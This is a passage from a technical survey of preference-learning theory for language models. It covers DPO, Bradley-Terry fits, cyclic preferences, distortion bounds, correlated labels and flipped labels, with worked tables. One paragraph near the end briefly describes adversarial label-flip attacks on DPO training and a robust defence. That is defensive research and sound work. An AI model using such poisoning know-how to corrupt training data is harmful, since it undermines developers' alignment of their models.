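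These runs don't contradict the limit on winner feedback, because MPO used scores on every response, not just the winner's identity, to separate preferred responses from dispreferred ones. In a comparison closer to the single-winner case, Gupta and colleagues trained two 7- to 8-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback with several losses, including a version of MPO with one preferred response against the rest.

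| Loss | Length-controlled win rate, Mistral | Length-controlled win rate, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 16.6% | 16.9% |
| One preferred against the rest | 15.2% | 17.3% |
| MPO | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| MPO weighted by distance from the average score | 20.3% | 20.1% |

Across both models and four measures of quality, the version with one preferred response beat DPO in only two of eight cases. So MPO's gain seems to come from using the scores and several preferred responses, not from extra dispreferred ones alone.

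Li and colleagues varied the number more directly, with images in place of responses. They kept the text answer fixed and trained the model to give it a higher probability with the right image than with k wrong ones. Results on three benchmarks peaked at k = 3, and on HallusionBench, the one that tests for visual errors, five wrong images did worse than three. The formula 1 + 1/k predicts that the gains level off, since going from three to five saves only another 10% of labels, but it doesn't predict a decline. Li and colleagues suspect that the additional images were redundant or of low quality.

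The choice of wrong images mattered at least as much as their number. The proposed method, which picks images that differ both from the right one and from each other, had the best average result on all three models trained. With three images picked at random, two of the models did worse than after ordinary DPO on text alone. One changed by −0.4% from its starting model, compared with +3.9% after text-only DPO, and the other by +8.6%, compared with +13.1%.

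In *PerPO*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested the widest range of set sizes. They trained a vision-language model to locate objects described in words. The reward was the overlap between the predicted and true positions, so a computer could rank any number of answers without human labels. PerPO fits all pairs in the ranking and gives more weight to those with a large difference in reward, while DPO used only the best and worst answers. The figures are accuracies on two test sets.

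| Answers sampled per prompt | DPO, RefCOCO+ | PerPO, RefCOCO+ | DPO, RefCOCOg | PerPO, RefCOCOg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.9 | 55.4 | 54.0 | 57.3 |
| 4 | 52.2 | 56.2 | 54.6 | 58.6 |
| 8 | 52.6 | 57.0 | 55.2 | 59.3 |
| 12 | 52.7 | 57.4 | 55.4 | 59.4 |
| 20 | 52.9 | 57.4 | 55.4 | 59.7 |

PerPO achieved most of its improvement with eight answers, and the paper attributes the levelling-off to a lack of variety among additional answers. On a general test of image understanding, the model did best with only two answers.

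On RefCOCO+, DPO gained as much from the larger samples as PerPO did, even though it trained on only one dispreferred answer per prompt. The best answer in a larger sample is better, and that alone can improve training. This fits with *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, which emphasizes the preferred response. On RefCOCOg, PerPO gained 2.4 points and DPO 1.4, so using the whole list may have helped there.

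The gap between PerPO and DPO is harder to interpret. With two answers there is only one pair, its weight is 1, and the two losses are identical, yet PerPO still scored 4.5 points higher on RefCOCO+. The methods must therefore differ in something other than the number of answers, and only the changes within each column are evidence about the value of larger samples.

Gains also level off for text models when developers train on pairs picked from a larger pool. In *DCRM* (2025), training on pairs picked from a pool of five responses raised a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's score on one benchmark from 12.6 to 22.4, while a pool of eight raised it to 23.4. The paper suggests that responses from one source model are too alike for large pools to help much.

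### Counting by label, by response and by prompt

The size of such a dataset depends on whether one counts prompts, responses or pairs. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes a dataset with 2,243 prompts, 5,329 rejected responses and 5,386 preference pairs. Nearly all the prompts have a single accepted response, and most have two or three rejected ones. If all the responses to a prompt were equally good, the pairs would carry as much information as about 3,100 independent pairs. Experts wrote the accepted response in 91% of the pairs, so the accepted responses are probably much better than the rejected ones. In that case the pairs overlap less and the equivalent number of independent pairs is closer to 5,386, but each pair also carries less information.

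When the responses are equally good, the best k depends on which resource is scarce. The table shows how many independent pairs the data is equivalent to under two budgets, with one winner label per prompt.

| Dispreferred responses k | 300 prompts, any number of responses | 1,200 responses, any number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 600 |
| 3 | 450 | 450 |
| 7 | 525 | 263 |
| 11 | 550 | 183 |

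When prompts or labels are scarce, larger sets are better. When the cost lies in writing or reading responses, pairs are best. Most projects fall in between, because a labeler has to read the prompt once however many responses follow. Suppose reading the prompt takes as long as reading c responses. A label then costs c + k + 1 units of time and carries k/(k + 1) of the covariance, and the information per unit of time is highest at

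k = √(1 + c)

For a short question, c is close to 0 and pairs are the best choice. For a document that takes as long to read as eight summaries of it, three dispreferred responses are best, which is the best-of-four format that Ziegler and colleagues used.

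## Preferences that no single reward can explain

Almost every theorem so far assumes that one reward underlies all the labels. Maximum likelihood produces a reward even when this assumption is false. In that case, as labels accumulate, the estimate converges to the closest Bradley-Terry approximation of what labelers prefer. That approximation can predict their choices badly, and it can depend on which pairs the developer compared.

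### Cycles, and consistent orders that still don't fit

Suppose instead that labelers comparing the sunset responses A, B and C prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 60% of the time. Social choice theorists, who study how groups make decisions, call this a Condorcet cycle. No single reward can agree with the majority on every pair, because it would have to put A above B, B above C, and C above A.

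The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. This is because, at the optimum, the share of wins that the model predicts for each response must equal its actual share. Here each response wins 60% of the time against one rival and 40% against the other, which is half overall. Predicting 50% when the true figure is 60% adds

0.6 log(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.020

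to the average loss per comparison, measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Collecting more labels can't reduce this figure.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that a reward can represent the majority's preferences only if they contain no cycle, and that checking sets of three responses is enough to tell whether a cycle exists. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form a cycle.

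The Bradley-Terry model requires the log-odds of preferences to add up, as well as a consistent order. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, each pair has log-odds of 0.847. These sum to 1.694, so A must beat C 84% of the time. If A actually beats C only 70% of the time, the order is still consistent, but no reward reproduces all three probabilities.

| True preferences: A over B, B over C, A over C | Best Bradley-Terry fit | Excess loss per comparison |
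|---|---|---|
| 70%, 70%, 84% | 70%, 70%, 84% | 0 |
| 70%, 70%, 70% | 64%, 64%, 76% | 0.008 |
| 60%, 60%, 40% (a cycle) | 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.020 |

In the middle row, the fitted reward still orders every pair correctly, so the mismatch distorts the reward gaps without reducing accuracy. The cycle also reduces accuracy, because any ranking of the three responses agrees with the majority on at most two of the three pairs. This limits accuracy to 53%, compared with 60% for always choosing the response the majority prefers.

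### Triangle-curl

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* measures the mismatch with a quantity called triangle-curl. Let f(y, y′) be the log-odds that labelers prefer y to y′. Under the Bradley-Terry model f is a reward gap, so the gaps around any triangle of responses cancel. The curl of a triangle is whatever remains:

curl = f(y₁, y₂) + f(y₂, y₃) + f(y₃, y₁)

The curl is 1.22 for the cycle above and 0.85 for the consistent order in the middle row. Triangle-curl, written I, is the average squared curl over three responses drawn independently from the same source as the data. Wills and colleagues prove that I is zero exactly when some reward reproduces all the preference probabilities. When I is above zero, changing the loss function doesn't make such a reward possible if the model still compares responses by subtracting one score from another.

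If the scores can be as flexible as necessary, the lowest achievable excess logistic risk satisfies

(q²/6) · I ≤ lowest excess risk ≤ I/24

The lower bound also requires every preference probability, both true and predicted, to lie between q and 1 − q.

To prove both bounds, Wills and colleagues split f into a difference of scores and a remainder. The least-squares score for a response is its average log-odds against a random alternative. The remainders on the three sides of a triangle are uncorrelated, so their mean squares add up to the mean squared curl, I, and each is I/3. The logistic loss has a second derivative of at most 1/4, so the remainder adds at most 1/8 · I/3 = I/24 to the expected loss. The lower bound follows because the second derivative is also at least q² in the allowed range.

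For the 60% cycle, q can be any value below 0.4. If we count only comparisons between two different responses, the lower and upper bounds on the excess loss are then 0.013 and 0.021, and the exact value is 0.020.

Triangle-curl is harder to measure on real data because it requires labels on all three sides of a triangle. Typical reward-model datasets compare each response only once, so they contain no triangles. Wills and colleagues leave building an estimator to future work.

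### The part of the error that more labels reduce

The table below gives in full the three terms of their bound on DPO's excess risk. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. R is the largest difference the cap on scores allows, v is the number of inputs to the network, and s, between 0 and 1, describes how smooth the best score is.

| Source of error | Term in the bound | Effect of more labels | Effect of a larger network |
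|---|---|---|---|
| Limited model capacity | c · (depth × width)^(−4s/v), ignoring logarithms | None | Falls |
| Structural mismatch | I/24 | None | None |
| Estimation | 8 · complexity + 2 log(1 + exp(R)) · √(log(2/δ)/(2n)) | Falls | Can rise |

The complexity term is the Rademacher complexity introduced earlier. The capacity term falls very slowly when a network has many inputs. With v = 40 and s = 1, the product of depth and width must be about 1,000 times larger to halve the capacity term. The theorem shows that a larger network can remove this error in principle, but a developer can't use it to determine how large a language model should be.

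In the cycle, estimation error soon becomes small compared with structural mismatch. Only two of the three scores are free, so the estimation error in large samples is about 1/n nats. At 50 labels it equals the 0.020 nats from structural mismatch. At 5,000 labels it is 0.0002, and 99% of the excess loss comes from the mismatch. The accuracy guarantee depends on excess risk through calibration, so it stops improving too.

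### What fitting recovers

Pukdee and colleagues describe when data do fit the Bradley-Terry model. They divide the share of the dataset in which y beats y′ by the share in which y′ beats y. The model fits if and only if this ratio equals h(y)/h(y′) for some positive function h, and the reward is then log h.

Data with independently drawn winners and losers, such as the pairs from a strong and a weak generator described earlier, always pass this test. Nobody compared the responses, so the dataset can't contain a cycle even if people's preferences are cyclic. Its good fit is therefore no evidence that one reward explains what people want.

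Independence between winners and losers is enough for a Bradley-Terry model to fit the preferences, but it isn't necessary. If labelers only compare A with B, the winner determines the loser, yet the model can match any win rate between 0 and 1. Pukdee and colleagues prove a weaker converse, that whenever preferences fit the model, some other dataset with independent winners and losers would contain the same preferences.

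When no reward fits, maximum likelihood with unlimited data finds the reward that minimises

average over pairs of KL(true preference, predicted preference)

where each pair counts in proportion to how often the dataset compares it. The comparison plan therefore affects which reward the developer ends up with. Under a correct model it affects only the precision of the estimate, provided the comparisons determine every weight.

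In the 60% cycle, a developer could make any of the three responses rank first by changing how often each pair is compared, even if labelers' preferences stayed the same. Suppose 45% of comparisons are between A and B, 45% between B and C, and only 10% between A and C. The best fit then ranks A first and C last, and predicts that A beats C 61% of the time, although labelers prefer C 60% of the time. B ranks first if A and B are the rarely compared pair instead, and C ranks first if B and C are.

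Pukdee and colleagues also give an error bound for misspecified models, but they assume that a true reward exists outside the developer's class of rewards.

### Consistent users can add up to an inconsistent population

Labelers don't have to be irrational to produce such data. Suppose two equally large groups each follow a Bradley-Terry model. One group prefers A to B by a reward gap of 2 and is indifferent between B and C. The other is indifferent between A and B and prefers B to C by a gap of 2. If the developer pools their labels, A beats B 69% of the time, B beats C 69% of the time, and A beats C 88% of the time. A single Bradley-Terry model that matched the first two rates would predict 83% for A over C. The rates differ because an average of logistic curves is generally not a logistic curve.

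With two equal groups the pooled majority can't form a cycle, because it always favours the response with the higher average reward. With three groups it can:

| Group | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third of users | 2.1 | 0 | −2.1 |
| One third of users | −2.1 | 2.1 | 0 |
| One third of users | 0 | −2.1 | 2.1 |

Two groups prefer A to B by 2.1, and each picks A 89% of the time. The third group prefers B by 4.2 and picks A 1.5% of the time. On average, A beats B 60% of the time, and by symmetry B beats C and C beats A at the same rate. Each group's preferences are consistent, but together they produce the cycle from the first example.

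### How much average utility a single reward can lose

A mismatch in predicted probabilities matters most if it leads to a policy that serves people badly. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and labels pairs by a Bradley-Terry model with rewards equal to R times those utilities, so R is again the largest possible reward gap. The distortion of a training method is

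(average utility of the best policy) / (average utility of the learned policy)

in the worst case over populations, with unlimited labels. A distortion of 1 would mean that nothing is lost.

They prove that if each user labels only one pair, no method can guarantee a distortion below

F = (R/2) · [1 + exp(−R)] / [1 − exp(−R)]

when there are many responses to choose from. For the two-stage route of fitting one reward and then optimising it, the distortion is at most F² as long as nothing holds the policy near a reference. For large R it lies between about R and R²/4. DPO has the same distortion in their setting.

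| Largest reward gap R | Unavoidable distortion F | Upper limit for a single fitted reward, F² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The loss arises because a label records which response a user prefers but reveals little about how strongly. Following the construction in their proof, take R = 5 and suppose 2.5% of users get a utility of 1 from response A and 0 from every other response. The remaining users get 0 from A and 0.01 from every other response. A's average utility is 0.025, about 2.5 times that of any other response. Yet labels split 50–50 on every pair, because most users' weak preference against A offsets the strong preference of the 2.5% who favor it. With one label per user, a method can't distinguish A from the other responses and can only pick at random.

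With several labels from each user, a method could identify the small group that always chooses A. But standard methods pool labels without regard to who gave them, and Gölz and colleagues extend the lower bound to those methods.

Their finite-sample bounds add an error term that shrinks roughly as 1/√n. More labels bring the learned policy closer to its limit but don't change the distortion at that limit.

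### When the policy must stay near a reference

Limiting how far the policy may move can make the loss from a single reward much larger. The numbers below come from another of their constructions, with R = 5.

| Users | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% majority | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% minority | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

Suppose C appears in the data 200 times as often as A or B, so A and B face C in nearly all their comparisons. Both usually lose, but B wins 3.6% of the time and A only 3.2%, because the minority's strong preference for B outweighs the majority's slight preference for A. The fitted reward therefore ranks B above A.

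This error does no harm if the policy can produce C. But if the reference policy almost never produces C, the KL limit restricts the policy to A and B. Reward maximisation then picks B, whose average utility is about one sixth of A's. Gölz and colleagues prove that in such examples the distortion can grow exponentially with R. If the two responses in a pair aren't sampled independently, no function of R bounds the distortion.

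The example works only if the compared responses differ greatly from those the reference policy writes. Researchers don't yet know whether the exponential loss can occur without that difference. The same theory applies to Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by fitting one Bradley-Terry model to votes from many kinds of users. Because Chatbot Arena deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often, Gölz and colleagues warn that its ranking may be sensitive to how often it pairs particular models.

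### Representations that hide a disagreement

A reward model can avoid a cycle by failing to notice the difference between two responses. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, prove that the excess loss of any reward built on a representation is exactly the sum of two parts:

- embedding loss, from treating different responses as identical;
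- agreement cost, from failing to match the preferences that remain visible with a single score per response.

In their example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. The features are (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (1, 1) for C. A representation that keeps only the first number makes A and C identical. Since A beats B two thirds of the time and C beats B one third of the time, together they appear to tie with B. Equal scores fit this perfectly, so there is no agreement cost, but the embedding loss is 0.057 nats per comparison of different responses. A representation that keeps both numbers has no embedding loss and an agreement cost of 0.057 nats.

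Dong and colleagues conclude that richer representations involve a tradeoff between embedding loss and agreement cost, and they prove a lower bound on each. As the representation becomes more detailed, the bound on embedding loss never rises and the bound on agreement cost never falls. In experiments with simulated users, joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgments of chatbot answers, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose with more dimensions. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

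The theory doesn't explain that intermediate minimum. If a richer representation includes everything in the simpler one, a reward can ignore the additional features and do at least as well. The lowest achievable total therefore can't rise, and in the example it stays at 0.057. A minimum at an intermediate size probably reflects how the rewards were fitted. Limited data is also a reason to prefer fewer features, because each one adds estimation error.

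### Learning preferences without a reward

The alternative to a single reward is a general preference model, which takes two responses together and predicts which one will win. Such a model can represent a cycle, but with no scores to maximise, the developer needs a different definition of the best policy. Nash learning from human feedback chooses a policy that wins at least half the time, on average, against every rival policy. In the 60% cycle, that policy writes A, B and C equally often, because one that always wrote A would usually lose to C.

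Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning has a distortion of exactly F, the lowest possible, whatever the reference policy and KL limit. The proof is short. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, so straight lines above and below the logistic curve limit a policy's win rate in terms of average utility:

win rate − ½ ≤ R/4 · (own utility) − [σ(R) − ½] · (rival's utility)

The Nash policy wins at least half the time against the policy with the highest average utility, so the left-hand side is at least 0 when that policy is the rival. Rearranging shows that the rival's utility is at most F = R / (4[σ(R) − ½]) times the Nash policy's.

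The price is a larger amount of information to learn. With m separate responses, a Bradley-Terry model has m − 1 free scores, whereas a general model has m(m − 1)/2 free win rates. For 100 responses that is 99 scores against 4,950 win rates. The finite-sample bound for Nash learning reflects this. With one label per user and m equally common responses, the sampling error is at most of order

(m/R) · √(log(mn)/n)

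for large n, so the number of labels in the guarantee grows as m², ignoring logarithms. For Bradley-Terry scores with R fixed, the number needed for a given average error grows only in proportion to m.

A developer can reduce this cost by restricting the possible preference patterns. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) considers a finite set 𝒫 of candidate preference models and a fixed dataset. Its theorem compares how the learned policy and the equilibrium policy do against their toughest opponents. The shortfall is at most

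√(32 · C · log(|𝒫|/δ) / n) + (allowance for a weaker opponent)

C measures how well the data cover contests between the equilibrium policy and a chosen opponent. If the toughest opponent is poorly covered, the theorem's bound can use a better-covered one instead, with the difference in strength added to the bound. General preferences therefore keep the 1/√n rate, but they increase the number of labels needed through C and the size of 𝒫. Suppose a developer had 100 separate responses and set each win rate or score to one of ten levels. Then log|𝒫| would be about 50 times larger for win rates than for scores, and at equal coverage the guarantee would require about 50 times as many labels.

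Coverage is also harder to achieve. A pessimistic reward learner only needs data that cover the best policy. *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, in games between several agents, data covering only the equilibrium policy are not enough to find it. For example, if response A beats every other response, data on A alone can't establish this, because the developer also needs to know how A does against each serious rival.

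*REBEL* (2024), which trains policies by regression on differences in reward, makes the corresponding assumption when it extends its analysis to general preferences, namely that the data cover comparisons between the equilibrium policy and all other policies. The paper conjectures that this stronger requirement is unavoidable without a single reward, and leaves open exactly how much coverage is necessary.

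## Labels and models that differ from the assumed ones

Besides a single reward behind all the labels, most of the theorems assume that labels are independent, that each label records the labeler's actual preference, that no response is certain to win, and that the learner starts with features in which the reward is linear. Real data and models depart from all of these assumptions, and some departures increase the number of labels needed far more than others.

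### Labels that share a prompt or a labeler

More labels reduce the error because their noise cancels. It cancels less when labels tend to be off in the same direction, as happens when one person with a taste for long answers supplies 200 of them. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If N labels come in groups of m, and the noise in any two labels from the same group has correlation ρ, then

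effective number of labels = N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply this correction to people who label preferences.

MultiPref, a dataset used in *ResponseRank* (2025), has 10,461 comparisons on 5,323 prompts. A pool of 227 annotators gave each comparison four labels, for a total of 41,844, or about 8 per prompt and 184 per annotator. The correlations in the table are invented for illustration.

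| What the labels in a group share | Labels per group | ρ | Effective number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | – | 41,844 |
| Prompt | 8 | 0.05 | 31,000 |
| Annotator | 184 | 0.01 | 14,800 |
| Annotator | 184 | 0.05 | 4,100 |

A weak correlation loses the most information in large groups. Asking the same 227 people for four times as many labels would raise the last figure only to 4,400, and no number of labels from them could raise it above 227/0.05 = 4,540. New annotators would add information in proportion to their number. The same formula applies to rank-breaking, where the 36 pairs in a ranking of nine have a design effect of 3.33, which corresponds to a ρ of 1/15.

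How much repeated prompts matter depends on the dataset. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found almost no repeated prompts among Chatbot Arena's votes on the same two models, and keeping only one vote per prompt changed the estimated margins by at most 0.0007. By contrast, the 22,561 test pairs in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) come from only 12,554 prompts, so the paper groups its results by prompt. A developer can also group labels by annotator, for example by resampling each annotator's labels together instead of one at a time when calculating standard errors.

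The formula covers noise that would average out over enough annotators, but not a bias that they all share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressful working conditions could push many annotators' judgments the same way for long periods. The fitted reward would then converge to the shifted preferences, however many labels the developer collected. They propose a plan for testing this hypothesis but have not measured such a shift.

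### Flipped labels

A labeler who prefers the worse response hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Under Bradley-Terry this happens 27% of the time at a reward gap of 1, and the frequency is what reveals the size of the gap. A misclick is different, because it reverses the label at the same rate however large the gap is. If each label flips with probability ε, a response that should win with probability p wins in the data with probability

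½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

so its advantage over one half shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ε. The number of labels needed to find the order of a pair grows as one over the square of that advantage, so flips multiply it by about 1/(1 − 2ε)². That is 1.6 for a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 for 20% and 25 for 40%.

Flipped labels harm the measurement of a large gap much more. The table assumes a flip rate of 10%, and its last column also assumes that the developer knows the rate.

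| True reward gap | Better response should win | Better response wins in the data | Gap implied if one ignores the flips | Labels needed to measure the gap, relative to no flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 60% | 0.40 | 1.6 times |
| 1 | 73% | 68% | 0.78 | 1.7 times |
| 2 | 88% | 80% | 1.4 | 2.3 times |
| 5 | 99.3% | 89% | 2.1 | 22 times |

At a gap of 5, real wins for the worse response are so rare that flipped labels far outnumber them. Unlike Bradley-Terry noise, flip noise doesn't fade as the gap grows, so the second factor of 1/γ, which cancelled in large samples of clean labels, returns. Random flips alone can also make data violate the Bradley-Terry model, because the implied gaps no longer add up across pairs.

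Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct for flips by changing the loss. Let L be the DPO loss for the label as recorded and L′ the loss for the opposite label. Their robust loss is

[(1 − ε) · L − ε · L′] / (1 − 2ε)

The robust loss, averaged over the random flips, equals the DPO loss on the correct label. For example, if the learned margin is 2 in favour of sunset response A over D, the DPO loss is 0.13 when the label favours A and 2.13 when it favours D. With ε = 0.1, the robust loss is −0.12 if the recorded label favours A and 2.38 if it favours D. When A is the correct label, the average robust loss is 0.9 × (−0.12) + 0.1 × 2.38 = 0.13, which matches the DPO loss for A.

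For log-linear policies whose training pairs cover the features well, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the reward lost is at most of order

√κ / [γβ(1 − 2ε)] · √(d/n)

where κ measures coverage. The guarantee therefore needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as with clean data, the same factor as for a single pair.

In a test with movie reviews, a sentiment classifier determined which of two reviews was more positive, and then 40% of the 10,000 training labels were flipped. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.88 with DPO and 0.99 with the robust loss, which equals DPO on clean labels. By the formula, those 10,000 labels were equivalent to only 400 clean ones, so this task probably needs few labels. The test also differs from the theory because the more positive review always won before the flips, and each review opening supplied up to six pairs.

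### Finding out how many labels are wrong

The robust loss requires a value for the flip rate ε, which Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning by cross-validation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, puts most annotation noise between 5% and 20%, without giving evidence. Repeated labels on one pair can't determine ε, because a win rate of 73% fits both a reward gap of 1 with no flips and a gap of 1.3 with 10% flips. Pairs in which one response is obviously better are more useful, since nearly every label favoring the worse response is an error.

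Disagreement with another model is weaker evidence that a label is wrong. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) scored several public preference datasets with a separate reward model, and the rejected response scored higher in a fair number of pairs. Some of those labels may be wrong, but the reward model also makes mistakes, and the Bradley-Terry model itself predicts that labelers will sometimes choose the worse response.

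The flip rate probably isn't constant either. Sun and colleagues assume the chance of a correct label depends on the annotator's ability and the reward gap, so pairs with close rewards are mislabeled most often. To get more reliable labels, they suggest comparing answers to different prompts, whose rewards differ more on average.

Many developers collect several labels per pair and discard the doubtful cases. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) had three to five annotators judge each pair, averaged the three most similar judgments, and dropped pairs with an average near zero. *ResponseRank* leaves out ties, which make up 26% of MultiPref's labels and which the Bradley-Terry model does not allow. Filtering removes errors, but it also changes the apparent reward gaps between responses. Suppose a developer keeps only pairs on which three independent labelers agree. The odds that the better response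 won are then the cube of the original odds, so every gap in the fitted reward triples. In DPO this has the same effect as dividing β by three, so the policy moves much further from the reference than the developer intended.

None of this protects against an attacker who chooses which labels to flip. In a log-linear policy, flipping a label changes that pair's part of the gradient by the same amount throughout training, β times the difference in features, so an attacker can pick the most damaging pairs in advance. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) uses this fact to design trimmed versions of DPO, whose worst-case guarantees hold only for log-linear policies and a limited number of flips.

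### When one response always wins

Some labels contain no randomness. If a program or model scores two responses and the label always favors the higher-scoring response, as in UltraFeedback, repeating the comparison gives the same label.

Such labels make the order easy to learn, but maximum likelihood has no finite solution, as with the unanimous batches described earlier, because doubling any reward that orders every training pair correctly lowers the loss. The bounds don't apply either, because they require a finite R. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* excludes this case by assuming that every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1.

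As a result, DPO produces a policy that ignores its reference. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, consider two responses, one of which always beats the other. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between them is infinite, so the optimal DPO policy never produces the losing response, however strong the KL penalty.

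The problem also arises when preferences aren't deterministic. If labelers prefer one response 80% of the time and the dataset contains a single label for the pair, the observed win rate is 0% or 100%. Most training sets have one label per pair, so a response that appears once and loses has an observed win rate of 0%. A model flexible enough to treat each pair separately can keep lowering its DPO loss by pushing the probability of every such response towards zero. Shared features and early stopping limit this in practice. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that the two-stage route is safer because developers usually regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite.

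### A finite target for the margin

Their own remedy is identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. In terms of the learned margin, the loss for a pair is proportional to

(learned margin − ½)²

IPO penalizes a margin that is too large as much as one that is too small. If the reference model generates two responses equally often and one is always preferred, IPO gives the preferred response a probability of 99.3% at β = 0.1, 62% at β = 1 and 51% at β = 10. DPO gives it 100% in all three cases.

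The target of ½ comes from a different definition of a good response, in which the reward is the chance that a response beats a random one from the data. This reward can't exceed 1 and doesn't require the Bradley-Terry model. With many labels, contradictory ones pull the margin below ½, and it settles at the difference between the two responses' average win rates. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that this solution is unique if the data cover every response that the reference model can produce. They give no rate at which estimates from finite samples approach it, and their experiments involve at most four responses.

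IPO doesn't correct flipped labels. Flips multiply all win-rate differences by 1 − 2ε, where ε is the flip rate, so with unlimited data they have the same effect as dividing β by 1 − 2ε. At a flip rate of 40%, the policy behaves as if β were five times larger. In the movie-review test, IPO's average reward was 0.82, below DPO's.

An older remedy is the conservative loss, (1 − ε) · L + ε · L′, which treats each label as if it might be wrong. For a pair with one label, this loss is lowest at a margin of log[(1 − ε)/ε], or 2.2 for ε = 0.1. By contrast, according to Chowdhury and colleagues, the robust loss adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to the strength of DPO's update on each pair, so the strength stays above that amount however large the margin grows. This suits their theorem, which caps the weights, but it increases the risk of unbounded margins for a flexible model with one label per pair.

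### Small changes near certainty

Near-certain labels also make predictions about other pairs unstable. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) considers three responses, with data comparing the first with the second and the second with the third. Log-odds add under Bradley-Terry, so these two comparisons determine the one between the first and third.

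Suppose the second response beats the third 2% of the time. If the first beats the second 98.01% of the time, the model predicts that the first beats the third 50% of the time. If the first beats the second 99.99% of the time, the prediction is 99.5%. (The paper prints 96%, but its formula gives 99.5%.) A change of about two percentage points in one win rate shifts the prediction this much because 98.01% and 99.99% correspond to reward gaps of 3.9 and 9.2. Telling the two rates apart takes many labels. Even after 100 comparisons, a response with a true win rate of 98.01% has a 13% chance of winning all of them.

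Xu and Kankanhalli calculate how common this sensitivity is by treating the two known win rates as a point in a square. The predicted win rate changes more than twice as fast as one of the known rates in 7% of the square, and more than ten times as fast in 0.3%. Although these areas are small, they lie at the corners, where the data falls when labels are nearly certain.

They also prove that the corresponding area is smaller for Plackett-Luce rankings of three or more responses, and infer that longer rankings make preference models more robust. But the theorem is about the probability that one response beats another for pairs, and the probability of one complete order for rankings, which is usually much smaller and so has less room to change. The two models make the same prediction for any single pair, so they are equally sensitive there.

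Xu and Kankanhalli used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on invented preferences among a dog, a cat and a bird. One animal beat a second in 99% of the examples comparing them, and the second's win rate over the third varied from 0 to 100%. No example compared the first with the third. As the win rate varied, the model's preference on this missing pair jumped from nearly 0 to nearly 100%. Some of the jumps occurred outside the region where the theory predicts them, which Xu and Kankanhalli tentatively attribute to the model's existing biases and to difficulties in optimisation.

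### Features that change during training

The d/n rate for linear rewards requires fixed features. If training also changes the layers that produce those features, the loss can have several local minima, and the feature differences between responses, which determine coverage, change as the model learns.

Chowdhury and colleagues extend their theorem to neural policies, but, as in the bound for nonlinear rewards covered earlier, one term doesn't shrink with more labels. For the error in the weights, it is of order

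B · √[ α₂/(γβ(1 − 2ε)) + α₁α₂B ]

where B caps the length of the weight vector, α₁ caps how fast the network's output changes with its weights, and α₂ caps how much that rate itself changes. For log-linear policies α₂ is zero and the term disappears. Otherwise a higher flip rate makes it larger.

A developer can apply the theory for fixed features by splitting the labels into two parts. The first part trains the whole network, and the second, on different prompts, fits only a new final layer. The features don't depend on the second part, so the theory can treat them as fixed. The reward still has to be linear in these features, and only the second part counts towards n.

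### Policies that can't express the reward

DPO also needs a policy class that can express the true reward, because its reward is β log(π/π₀). *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that when the class can't express the true reward, DPO with unlimited labels finds the closest reward that it can express. The closest reward depends on the comparison plan, as the result did for cyclic preferences, even though the labels here follow Bradley-Terry perfectly.

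The example has one prompt and three responses, here called E, F and G, with rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single adjustable number θ, which starts at 0, and gives E, F and G probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. Raising the probability of E relative to G therefore always lowers that of F. The table shows the policy DPO learns with β = 1, depending on which pairs dominate the data.

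| Training | θ | Probability of E, F, G | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, mostly E against G | 1 | 67%, 9%, 24% | 0.85 |
| DPO, mostly E against F | −0.5 | 19%, 51%, 31% | 1.20 |
| DPO, all pairs equally | −0.43 | 20%, 48%, 31% | 1.17 |
| Two-stage route with the exact reward | −1.0 | 9%, 67%, 24% | 1.42 |

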